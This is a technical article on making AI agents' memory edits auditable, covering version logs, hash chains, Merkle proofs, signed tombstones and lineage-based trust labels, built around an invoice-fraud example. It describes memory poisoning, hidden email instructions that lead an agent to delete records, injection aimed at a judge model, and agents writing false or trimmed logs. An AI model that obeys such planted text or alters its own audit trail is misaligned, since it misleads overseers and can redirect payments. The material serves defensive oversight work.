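Claude Managed Agents captures edits at the storage level. Every change to a memory, by an agent, a program or a person, adds a version to the store's history. Only redaction, which removes a version's text, can alter it afterwards. *Memory Versions*, Anthropic's technical reference, says each version includes an identifier, the time, the note's path, its full text, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text), the operation and the actor.

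The operation is "created", "modified" or "deleted". Renaming a note counts as a modification, and saving a note without changing anything adds no version. There is no operation for a merge, so if a team ran its own consolidation pass directly on such a store, the invoice edits would appear as six versions, and no field would connect E with B or C.

The actor is a person, a session, an API key (the credential a program uses to call the service) or a service account (a login that belongs to a program). The service records the actor at the time of the change and never updates the record, so the identifier may refer to a user or session that has since been deleted. A session entry doesn't name whoever started the session, so the reviewer has to look up the session to find out more.

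Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the log will show developers which agent and session a memory came from. This is true of a note like C, which an agent wrote while reading the email. For E, the log identifies only the session that ran the pass, so the reviewer still has to search its transcript. The service also helps the reviewer find out which agents relied on E, because an agent's reads appear among the session's events as ordinary tool calls.

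Versions belong to the store rather than to the individual memory, so they remain after the memory is deleted. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after the service writes it, and always keeps the recent versions of a live memory. The record of a deletion contains no text; the deleted text is in the previous version, which can expire before the deletion record does.

Suppose the agent wrote C on 4 May and an in-place pass deleted it on 20 May. The text of C is safe until 3 June and the deletion record until 19 June. If Acme first complains about an unpaid invoice on 10 June, the overseer may find a record that the pass deleted a note, but no longer the note that mentioned the email. A rule that a user wrote in January loses its protection as soon as the pass deletes it, because the exception for live memories stops applying and the text is well past its 30 days. The text of A is safer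 as long as A2 stays in the same file, because A then counts as an earlier version of a live memory. But Anthropic doesn't define "recent", so A might be removed after several more rewrites.

The documentation advises developers who need a longer history to export it. For memory that governs payments, a scheduled export is an obvious precaution, because a supplier may take more than a month to notice that its payments have gone elsewhere.

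Dreams avoid most of these problems because they leave the original store untouched, with C and D still live in it. The risk comes afterwards, when the developer follows Anthropic's suggestion to move sessions to the new store and then archive or delete the old one. Anyone who may have to explain the pass later should archive the old store, which makes it read-only, because deleting it destroys all of its memories and versions. The limit on a store has also risen from 2,000 memories to 10,000, so few teams will be able to rely on reading the before and after copies side by side.

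### Google's revisions and Letta's commits

A log can record more about a merge than Anthropic's does. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, when its Memory Bank service merges facts from a conversation into an existing memory, the revision stores those facts as they stood before the merge, along with the merged text. If B were already in memory and C came from a new conversation, the revision for E would contain C, and the previous revision would contain B. A developer can also label revisions with the identifier of a data source, such as the email of 4 May.

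Google keeps revisions for 365 days by default, compared with Anthropic's 30, but once a memory is deleted, its revisions remain accessible for at most 48 hours. If a pass deleted D early on a Saturday morning, D's text would be inaccessible before anyone came to work on Monday. Developers can also turn revisions off, for the whole service or for a single request, so an overseer needs to know who can change that setting.

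Letta makes software for agents with long-term memory. According to its *MemFS*, each agent's memory is a repository of text files in git, a version control system, and the software commits every memory edit to it. A commit is a saved set of file changes with an author, a time and a message. People can read the commits and the line-by-line differences between them in Letta's web app.

A Git commit can cover several files, so a pass can save the new E and the removal of B and C together. A reviewer would then find the merge in one place instead of having to piece it together from separate versions. Git still doesn't record that E came from B and C. The agent can state this in the commit message, but the statement is its own account and has the same weaknesses as any other declared link.

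A git history also has gaps between commits. An agent's edits stay on its local machine until it commits and pushes them, so it could act on a note that the shared history doesn't yet contain. Letta's version of dreaming runs background agents in separate working copies. Letta's *Context Repositories*, which announced the feature, describes how the software then merges their changes automatically, so a person sees the edits afterwards, if at all. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* explains that the software backs up the repository before a larger reorganisation, and that backup can serve as the "before" snapshot.

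### How IBM's records went missing

A well-designed log is no use if the software fails to write to it. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) frankly describe this problem at IBM, where they built a consolidation system called altk-evolve and shipped it in the company's products.

The system has a model read the transcript of each task and write one to three short lessons. The software then groups similar lessons, and a model merges those within a group when following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from. Jayaram and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and payments. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 practice runs produced 290 lessons, which were consolidated into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a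 single lesson each, and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons, about three each.

When the team turned the research code into a product, it found that provenance was missing. An earlier version of the merging step had rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped all other fields without raising an error. The losses included the support count and a tag that recorded how a guideline had been generated, which another team relied on. The same could easily happen to the invoice agent. If a developer adds an "outside source" field to C but forgets to update the code that merges notes, E will lack that field.

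The support count had a second fault. The model identified the lessons in a merge by number, and when it repeated a number, the software counted that lesson twice. The count was based on links the model had declared, although it looked like a measurement. An automated code reviewer noticed the double counting before any person did.

In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, one path through the code never called the function that writes memories, so the store did not change. An initial evaluation on 50 tasks found that memory had no significant effect, and the team learned only later that the agent had not been saving anything. An audit log of that store would have been empty, just like a log from a period in which nothing happened. Jayaram and colleagues now recommend checking that the number of stored entries grows.

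For the merging step, they introduced a conservation check. The software adds up support before and after consolidation, and the totals must match:

Σ support(g) = number of lessons,

where the sum runs over all guidelines g. With DeepSeek's lessons, both sides have to equal 290. If the model leaves a lesson out of its merges, the software carries it over word for word. A regression test, which runs whenever somebody changes the code, guards the rule.

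The invoice pass also deletes entries, so its check needs one more term: support before = support after + support deleted. If each old entry counts as one, the sum is 4 = 1 (A2) + 2 (E) + 0 (F) + 1 (D). If the pass lost D without writing a tombstone, the right side would come to 3 and the check would fail. But totals can agree by accident, for example if the software drops one lesson and counts another twice. Comparing lists of identifiers is stricter because every old entry must appear by name, either as a source or in a tombstone. Even a complete list can't show that A2 no longer includes the duty to ask Dana.

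The 144 single-source guidelines mattered a great deal. In its first consolidation prompt, the team asked for a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve that read well. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the 168 test tasks without memory, 82.7% with those twelve rules, and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines. The full set beat the twelve by eleven tasks, and the team treats differences of less than about five as noise. GLM-5.3-Flash showed a similar pattern inside CUGA. Its score rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with its full set of 164 guidelines, but only to 88.4% with the 29 best supported.

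Weaker models can't use so much text. gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and to 55.4% with a selection of about 29. The last figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose that selection by comparing set-ups on the test tasks. Jayaram and colleagues therefore keep every guideline in the store and choose among them when the agent starts a task. This also helps an overseer, because no guideline is deleted just to shorten the agent's prompt. The product also needs provenance to work, since the software selects guidelines by their support and by the task they came from.

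However, selecting by support is dangerous for instructions. A user states a rule like A once, so its support is one, and a filter that passes only well-supported entries would hide it from the agent.

A high count doesn't make an entry correct, either. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of a list until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service's default was 5. When it received five items, it assumed this was the last page and stopped, failing a task that it had passed without memory. After a person reworded the guideline, the agent passed again. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs, and they would not run an unattended memory loop without some further signal of correctness or recency. F could also acquire high support if the agent handled fifty genuine supplier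 emails before the fraudulent one.

### Keeping the history apart from what the agent reads

An overseer wants to keep every old entry, but an agent that reads them all may perform worse. Bronsdon cites a test from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent with an append-only memory did worse than one with no memory. A simulated agent had to pick the tool that worked for each type of task, and the right choice changed without warning partway through. After the change, an agent using the paper's system, TEPA, succeeded 95.0% of the time. The results were nearly identical when the tasks involved real files and programs.

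TEPA files each entry under a key, such as a customer's preference or a type of task, and gives it a state. Only active entries can reach the agent. When enough new outcomes contradict an entry, the software marks it as revoked and moves it to an archive, where an overseer can still read it. When Zhou and colleagues switched revocation off, success in the same phase fell to 21.1%, about the level of the append-only agent, so revocation accounts for almost all of the gain.

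They also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns the outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still right. The agent is better off with no memory when

ξη > b.

If a search returns an old bank account half the time and the agent uses it in 80% of those cases, the harm is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the rest of the memory would have to improve the success rate by 40 percentage points to offset this. Moving the old account to an archive reduces ξ to zero and keeps the record intact.

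These scripted tests used clean keys, but ordinary notes seldom have keys. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4%. In a test with changing user preferences, its best version did about as well overall as having no memory. TEPA also learns from failure, and revokes an entry only after at least three outcomes under the same key. For Acme's bank account, that could mean three payments to a fraudster. An overseer who learns that C is false should be able to revoke it immediately, along with E.

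Anthropic's version log already keeps old versions separate from the files the agent opens and makes them available through the service's API. A developer who attaches a dream's old store alongside the new one removes that separation.

Hiding a revoked entry from the consolidation pass creates a different risk, because a later pass could add the entry again. The email of 4 May is still in the mailbox, and that day's transcript still contains the account number, so a pass that reads the transcript could record C as a new insight. The pass, or a program that checks its output, therefore needs access to the list of revoked entries, even though the working agent does not.

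## Protecting the record against later alteration

Suppose Acme complains in June about an unpaid invoice, and the overseer opens the log of the 20 May pass. The log lists B as the only source of E. Either the pass recorded its sources wrongly, or somebody removed C from the record afterwards. An ordinary log file looks the same in both cases. Cryptographic methods can show whether anyone changed the record after the pass wrote it, but not whether the record was correct when it was written.

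### Who might alter the record

The fraudster who sent the email of 4 May wants every mention of it deleted. He may not have to break into anything, because a hidden instruction in a later email could get the agent to delete those mentions for him.

The agent can also change the log if the file is in the same folder as its notes. This could happen without any bad motive, since an agent told to tidy up might shorten a long log just as it would a long note.

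The operator, the company that runs the agent, has more access and sometimes a reason to alter the record. If a finance employee instructed the pass to delete temporary notes and the company then lost money, the employee might want to reword that instruction. The hosting provider controls the disks, so a dishonest employee there could change anything on them.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, address the worst of these cases, in which nobody can trust the logger, the program that builds and signs the log. Such a logger can always destroy or change records in its custody, so they aim to make sure that somebody notices. Many earlier designs assumed that the logger was honest until a break-in and protected only the entries made before it. Assuming an untrusted logger from the start suits AI agents better, because an overseer often can't tell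 when an attacker began to influence an agent.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the text gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. Let r₁ be the record of A's rewrite, r₂ the merge of B and C, r₃ the deletion of D and r₄ the addition of F. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two texts, the chain is

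h₁ = H(start ‖ r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄).

If somebody deletes the mention of C from r₂, the stored h₂ no longer matches the record. To hide the change, they have to replace h₂, h₃ and h₄. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that stores such a chain of hashes in a plain text file. Each record holds its own hash and the previous one, and a short program recomputes all the hashes and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

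Anyone who can write to the whole file can run the same program and produce a new, valid chain. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops forgers who don't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a keyed chain on ten-record logs. The checker detected the tampering in all 500 trials, 100 for each of five kinds: changing a field, removing a middle record, swapping two records, replacing a hash with random characters, and forging the first record while patching the link to the second.

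The five kinds did not include cutting records off the end, which leaves a shorter chain with every link intact. F's record, r₄, comes last, so deleting it would hide F. A keyed chain also gives no protection against people who hold the key, and the checker must hold it.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, addresses a similar gap. An attacker can delete or replace a whole chain, so the defence signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history could disappear without anyone noticing immediately. A high-risk system might deposit the hash after every privileged action, while a simulator might do so only at the end of each mission.

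Teams that keep agent memory in git, as Letta does, already have a hash chain, because each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files and the previous commit's identifier. Someone with enough access can still rewrite the history, but this changes the latest identifier. A team that regularly sends that identifier to an outsider gets most of the protection with very little work.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

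Checking one record in a hash chain means going through every later record. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving a randomly chosen event is present in a log of 80 million events could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while it took about 3 KB with their tree-shaped log.

They built on the Merkle tree, in which each record gets a hash, each pair of hashes gets a joint hash, and so on up to a single root hash. The web's security system uses similar trees on a large scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, but an issuing authority might give one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs, where the site's real owner can find the false one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) is the current experimental specification, RFC 9162, which replaced RFC 6962. It notes that these logs do not prevent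 false certificates but help interested parties detect them. A log of memory edits has the same limitation and would not have stopped the pass from writing E.

Under their rules, the tree for the four invoice records looks like this:

```
              R4
            /    \
         x12      x34
        /   \    /   \
      x1    x2  x3    x4
      |     |   |     |
      r1    r2  r3    r4
```

The hashes at the bottom are x₁ = H(0 ‖ r₁) and so on. Above them,

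x₁₂ = H(1 ‖ x₁ ‖ x₂), x₃₄ = H(1 ‖ x₃ ‖ x₄), R₄ = H(1 ‖ x₁₂ ‖ x₃₄).

The leading 0 or 1 stops a forger from passing off a joint hash as a record.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. Suppose an auditor holds the root R₄ and wants to check r₃, the deletion of D. The logger sends r₃ with two hashes, x₄ and x₁₂. The auditor hashes r₃ to get x₃, hashes x₃ with x₄ to get x₃₄, hashes x₁₂ with x₃₄, and compares the result with R₄. If they match, r₃ is in the log exactly as the logger sent it. The auditor doesn't need to see any other record to do this check.

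A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received a root when the log had three records,

R₃ = H(1 ‖ x₁₂ ‖ x₃),

and R₄ after the fourth. The logger now sends x₃, x₄ and x₁₂. From x₁₂ and x₃ the auditor recomputes R₃, and from all three hashes R₄. If both match, the first three records are the same in both versions. Had somebody changed the reason in r₃ from "stale" to "at Lee's request" in between, x₃ would have changed, and no single value of x₃ could produce both roots.

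The proofs stay small because each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for a million records (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. In a chain of a million records, proving that a record is present would take about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 MB.

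Few memory stores need the tree. A pass that makes four edits a night produces 1,460 records a year, and an auditor can download and recompute a chain that long in moments. Crosby and Wallach consider chains workable where volumes are low or where every auditor receives every event. The tree is worthwhile when many customers share one log, or when an auditor should see the record of one edit but not the supplier details in the other records.

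An auditor can also use a tree to verify that a list of search results is complete. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the program that submits a record can flag it as important, and every joint hash above that record also carries the flag. An auditor who asks for all the flagged records also receives the tops of the branches that the logger left out, and checks that none of them carries a flag. If the software flagged every edit to a user's instruction, an overseer could request a year's worth and get r₁ and r₃ without reading thousands of notes about suppliers. But this works only if the software flags records correctly. If it had filed A as an observation, r₁ would be missing from the list and the proof would still be valid.

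### Lodging the root with somebody else

All of these checks compare the log with a root, so somebody has to hold a root that the logger can't replace. If the company keeps both the log and the only copy of R₄, an administrator can edit r₂, rebuild the tree and store a new root.

A dishonest logger can also maintain two trees, one with F for the finance team and one without it for the auditor. Each passes every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade their auditing methods by showing different views to different people. The remedy is for those people to compare the roots they received, which is called gossip, but the specification does not define how. Crosby and Wallach require the programs that submit records to pass each new root on to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. The logger can instead publish its roots where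 everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach suggest for a related time-stamping service.

The company in the invoice example could email the root to its outside accountants after each pass. The 32-byte root fits on one line and reveals nothing readable about suppliers. If the pass ends at 02:40 and the email leaves at 02:41, any later change to the entries covered by that root will produce a root that doesn't match the emailed one. With a weekly email, up to a week of edits could be rewritten without detection.

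Someone also has to check the log against the root. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the logger knows nobody will ever audit a root, it can tamper with the records under it, so the log is no longer tamper-evident. Random checks are enough to make repeated tampering very risky. But a mismatch doesn't show who changed the log or restore the original text, so the overseer needs a separate copy of the log as well as the root.

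### Signatures and tombstones

To create a digital signature, the writer signs with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to forge one. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system with a signed log in which each user, agent or tool allowed to write has its own key.

Separate keys for the user and the pass would have helped with A. The user's signature would cover the exact words "Ask Dana before paying any invoice over $5,000". The pass couldn't produce that signature for new wording, so A2 would have to carry the pass's own. A program could then list every case where software replaced text a person had signed, including A2, without anyone having to judge its meaning.

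Signing only works if the user's and the agent's private keys are kept separate. If one server holds both, whoever controls the server can sign as either. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, keeps its audit chain off the agent's machine and gives the agent no keys. This prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from rewriting the chain, although an administrator of the separate machine still could.

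Deletions need the same protection as other edits. In Ouyang and Hou's log, removing an entry adds a tombstone that records which entry was removed and why, and the hash of the original entry stays in the tree. With such a log, the overseer of the invoice agent could prove that D existed and that the pass removed it. Permanent records can conflict with a duty to erase personal data, but aiAuthZ reduces this problem by hashing fingerprints of the content. A team can then clear the content itself without breaking the chain.

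### MutMem's signed changes

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, applies these methods to a memory that changes with experience. Each entry has a weight w between 0.1 and 3 that affects how often a search returns it. When an entry leads to a good or bad outcome, the software records +1 or −1 and updates the weight:

w′ = w · exp(0.2 · j), where j = tanh(sum of all outcomes so far),

and cuts off any result outside the permitted range. For an entry with weight 1 and a single good outcome, j is about 0.76 and the new weight is 1.165. A special system identity called the housekeeper signs the company, the entry, the old and new weights, and the hash of the provenance record behind the change. The signature therefore fits only that change to that entry.

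MutMem also signs changes to an entry's trust status, with labels such as "unverified", "poison_likely" and "poison_refuted". A later label doesn't erase an earlier one. The system keeps the text of every entry and stores corrections as new versions. Entries can be deleted only by purging the whole database offline, so the system can't delete a single entry as the pass deleted D. Saidi did not test merges like E.

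In Saidi's tests, the database rejected unauthorised weight changes, including attempts to reuse a signed change for another entry or another company. When he altered stored weights, signatures and other fields directly, the checker detected every alteration. A signed change took about 5 milliseconds and 966 bytes on one machine. Saidi acknowledges that a thief with the housekeeper's key can authorise bad changes, that a database administrator can still overwrite the storage, and that someone who replaces both the database and everything the checker relies on can present a consistent forgery.

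Saidi's poisoning test shows that a valid signature is little evidence that an entry is true. He planted 500 false passages, five for each of 100 questions, through the system's normal route for new entries. The system accepted all 500 and gave them valid signatures. A separate detector then labelled them as likely poison. False passages reached the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions when searches ignored these labels, and for none when searches used them. Saidi had tuned the detector on the same material, so it would probably miss more of an unfamiliar attack.

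The weights have a similar weakness. If the software counted every completed payment as a good outcome, each payment to the fraudster would raise the weight of E, and the housekeeper would sign every increase.

### The 2025 proposal for checkpointed logs

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Merkle log for the actions of cooperating agents. Each agent signs a short event containing its identity, the time, the type of action and a hash of the context in which it acted. From time to time, the log issues a signed checkpoint containing the number of events, the Merkle root, a clock time and a counter. A separate proof server checks the proofs and signs a compact package for outside auditors.

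Their detailed example is the security approval that a cloud company needs before US government agencies can use its service. Agents collect an inventory, run scans and assemble the security plan, while people sign off on the scope, the remaining risks and the final decision. Each event links to the one before it, so an assessor can trace the plan back to the inventory and see who approved each stage. A consolidation pass could work the same way, with the human review recorded as a signed event before any agent uses the new store.

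For long logs, Malkapuram and colleagues sketch "checkpointed compaction", in which a second tree covers closed segments of the main log, which itself stays complete. They expect proofs to shrink from log₂ N hashes, for N events, to log₂ s + log₂ k, for k segments of s events each. But if the segments are equal and cover the whole log, then N = s · k and the two expressions are the same. With a million events in 1,000 segments of 1,000, a proof still needs about 10 + 10 = 20 hashes. The proof is shorter only if the auditor already holds the segment's root, in which case it needs about 10. One segment for each consolidation pass would suit an overseer well, since a single root would then cover everything the pass recorded. Malkapuram and colleagues leave compaction to future work and report no measurements of any part of the design.

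### What a valid log leaves open

Suppose that on 20 May the pass makes three edits and logs all three. If it also wrote F without logging it, the log, the signatures and the root at the accountants' office would be the same, so no check of these alone can detect the omission. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, that if a party can leave out an action without changing any independent record, no sound rule based on the available records can confirm that its log is complete. Signatures, chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only what that party submitted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

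Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a working agent in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a programming tool, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

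Records can lose content without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another programming tool, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or one other problem left its record incomplete in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, and a hash chain over those incomplete records would also have been valid.

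Dai and colleagues had better results when a separate program also recorded the traffic between the tool and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Looking for alterations by reading only the first record was much less reliable. In another set, three people read each record this way, and a majority of the three flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

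For a consolidation pass, the memory service's own version log can be the second record, provided the software running the pass can't write to it. Snapshots can also serve if a different account takes them. A mismatch between the snapshots and the log shows that the log is incomplete, but a match doesn't prove that it's complete, because snapshots miss short-lived entries. Zhao recommends testing a vendor's claim of "tamper-proof logs" by asking who else holds a checkpoint and which record the agent does not write.

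A log can also preserve an entry that was false when it was recorded. If a fault in the merging code records B as E's only source, the tree protects that error from later alteration. It also protects C, whether or not the email behind C was genuine.

Reasons have the same problem. The record r₃ proves that the pass recorded "stale" as its reason for deleting D, and that nobody has changed the word since. It doesn't prove that staleness caused the deletion, or that D was stale. Recording the reason early is still useful, because nobody can substitute a better excuse later. Zhao describes a similar limit for human approvals, where a log entry for a click on "confirm" is evidence of the click but not of what the person understood.

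### Separate credentials and write-once storage

Much of the protection does not require cryptography. The easiest step is to deny the agent and the consolidation pass permission to change the log. The software around them adds records under its own login, so an agent that follows a fraudster's hidden instruction can damage its notes but not their history.

Some cloud services offer write-once storage, which can lock a file against changes and deletion until a set date. The lock also stops the operator's own administrators, unless the settings let them lift it. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of such products depends on their working correctly. Their hash tree combines well with this kind of storage because the hash of a completed branch never changes, so the logger can write it once.

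The table compares the measures, assuming that the operator runs the log on a provider's machines and holds its keys.

| Measure | Agent, or an attacker using its access | Operator's administrator | Hosting provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate credentials | Prevents changes | No protection | No protection |
| Write-once storage | Prevents changes | Prevents changes until the lock expires | Depends on the provider's honesty |
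| Hash chain alone | Detects careless changes | Detects careless changes | Detects careless changes |
| Keyed chain or signatures | Detects changes to existing records | No protection, since he has the keys | Detects them only if the keys are out of its reach |
| Chain or tree with its latest hash held outside | Detects changes made after the deposit | Detects changes made after the deposit | Detects changes made after the deposit |

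Most teams should probably start with separate credentials and locked storage, which prevent the most likely damage, and then send the latest hash in a simple hash chain to an outsider after each pass. On a hosted service such as Anthropic's, the team can build the chain from its exports of the version history. The service's own hash for each version covers only that version's text, so the remaining hashes would all still be correct if a version were missing.

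## Tracing a merged memory back to its sources

A tamper-evident log preserves wrong links as well as right ones, so the links have to be right when the software records them. Attribution means working out which sources influenced an entry, and how strongly. In the invoice example, it has to connect E with the email of 4 May, even though E doesn't mention an email.

### Why searching for the words fails

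An overseer can't rely on a text search to find a merged entry's sources, because developers ask the model to rewrite sentences rather than copy them. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, prompts the model to write one shorter paragraph that keeps every unique fact. The software then runs three checks before it replaces the originals. One compares wording and requires only 45% of the originals' content words (those left after dropping "the", "of" and the like) to survive. E would pass this check because it keeps about half of the content words in B and C, though "email" and "4 May" are among those missing. Another check, a vote by model judges on whether the merge lost anything, might still stop E. F is even harder to match, since the only content word it shares with C is "email".

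The software can record the links during the merge, or someone can infer them afterwards. *H-Mem* (2026) records them during the merge. Its prompt requires the model to list at least two source entries for every merged entry, as well as the entries it left unmerged. Under this rule, the pass should have listed B and C as the sources of E, and it should not have written F unless it could list two source entries for it. But the model writes the list itself and may leave out a source.

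*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) takes the second approach. Its program, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after the run and traces outside text to risky actions such as payments. It starts with the checks that need the least computation. It looks for a random code that it planted in the outside text, then for shared strings of characters, then for similar meaning, first in the whole source and then passage by passage. If nothing matches, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. NeuroTaint saves its labels with each stored note, so a trace can continue in a later session.

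Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios, half with a real flow from source to action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a path exists between source and action, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance too much. Most of its false alarms came from actions that only shared the source's topic, or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. Both kinds of error seem likely in a store where dozens of notes mention Acme.

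Removing a source to see what changes is a general technique. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists it among current methods, along with gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each word) and citations that the model generates. A full test needs another model call for every source left out, so the paper studies how few calls are enough to estimate all the effects at once. The test can also miss duplicates, because if two emails give the same new account, leaving out either one changes nothing and both look harmless.

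### MemLineage's graph and its three ways to weigh a link

MemLineage, the system with the signed log that Ouyang and Hou presented in May 2026, records the links between entries as the agent writes. Each entry lists its parents, which are the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it mattered to the new entry. These lists form a lineage graph. Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set the weights.

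The simplest method, Coarse, gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. It needs no extra computation and includes every parent the software had a record of, but it also includes every entry that had no influence.

In the second method, another model acts as a judge and scores each candidate parent's influence from 0 to 1. This takes one extra call to a small model for every write. The fraudster's email might contain text aimed at the judge, so the software passes each candidate as a quoted data field and instructs the judge not to obey anything inside it. The software also cuts each candidate to 2,000 characters and allows at most 20. A dream over 100 sessions would exceed 20 candidates, and the character limit would cut off a sentence near the end of a long email before the email reached the judge.

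The third method reads the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. It adds them up over all layers ℓ and attention heads h (the parallel units within a layer):

w(p, c) = Σ attn_{ℓ,h}(c, p),

where p is the parent and c the new entry. The total grows with the number of layers and heads, so a team would have to rescale it to fit between 0 and 1. It also needs a model whose internals the team can read, which rules out most commercial services. Ouyang and Hou call this the strongest of their three methods, but they left measuring it to later work, and there are reasons for doubt. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), earlier tests found attention-based attribution accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. The paper also points out that attention heads have different roles, so a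 plain sum probably mixes useful signals with useless ones.

All three methods depend on the list of candidate parents. By default, MemLineage takes this list from the agent's most recent retrieval. If the pass opened C, then B, and then wrote E, the list would apparently contain only B, unless the calling program named both parents. This default suits a chat agent that looks something up and makes a note. A consolidation pass reads many notes before it writes, so a team would need to put everything the pass has read on the list.

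### How a trust label passes from parent to child

A trust label marks whether an entry descends from a trusted or an outside source. MemLineage uses four levels, and a higher number means less trust: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external. A new entry takes the highest level among its strongly linked parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

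The threshold τ (tau) separates strong links from weak ones, and the rule ignores parents at or below it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists under this rule. Suppose a chain of entries p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ starts at level 2 or 3, and every link in it has a weight above τ. Then the last entry is also at level 2 or 3. The proof goes one link at a time:

1. By assumption, p₀ has a level of at least 2.
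2. The link from p₀ to p₁ is above τ, so p₀ is one of the parents whose levels the rule compares. The maximum of a set that contains a number of at least 2 is itself at least 2. So p₁ has a level of at least 2.
3. The same argument takes the label from p₁ to p₂, and so on to pₖ.

An entry's label is the maximum over its parents, so adding a trusted parent can't lower it. Mixing an outside claim with a user's statements therefore doesn't remove the label, and neither does summarising it again. But the theorem assumes that every link along the path is strong, meaning above τ. If one link is at or below τ and no other strong path leads to the entry, the label doesn't reach it.

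In the invoice example, A and D come from users and have level 0. Let B, the agent's own observation, have level 1. The email is external and has level 3. Suppose the pass had all four notes in its context, a judge gave the scores in the last column, and τ = 0.3.

| Entry | Level if everything in context counts | Level with a judge (invented scores) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 3, from the email | 3 (email 0.9) |
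| E | 3, from C | 3 (B 0.7, C 0.8) |
| F | 3, from C | 0 (C 0.2, the rest lower) |
| A2 | 3, from C | 0 (A 0.9) |

Both methods label E correctly. Coarse also marks A2 as external, although everything in A2 came from a user. The judge gets A2's origin right but scores C low as a parent of F, because the two texts have little in common. F then has no strong parent, so MemLineage treats it as trusted.

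The rule also cannot express independent confirmation, such as P, the note of Dana's call to Acme. The algebra of Green and colleagues can give an entry backed by either C or P the looser of their two labels. MemLineage uses the highest level among all strong parents, so an entry that draws on both C and P stays at level 3, and a person has to clear it some other way.

The labels take effect when the agent tries something sensitive, such as making a payment. A program outside the model finds the memory entries that mention the payment's details and checks their levels. Depending on the team's policy, it can refuse the payment, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the suspect detail with one from a trusted source. For Acme, the replacement could be the old account number from the company's supplier file.

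### Why long chains need a lower threshold

Ouyang and Hou also tested what happens if the judge becomes less confident at each step. They set the weight of the k-th link to

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1).

The first link has a weight of 0.9, the second 0.63 and the third 0.441. The fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. The label reaches the end of the chain only if the weight of the last link, which is the weakest, is above τ.

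| Links in the chain | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | label kept | label kept | label kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | label kept | label kept | label kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | label kept | label kept | label lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | label kept | label lost | label lost |

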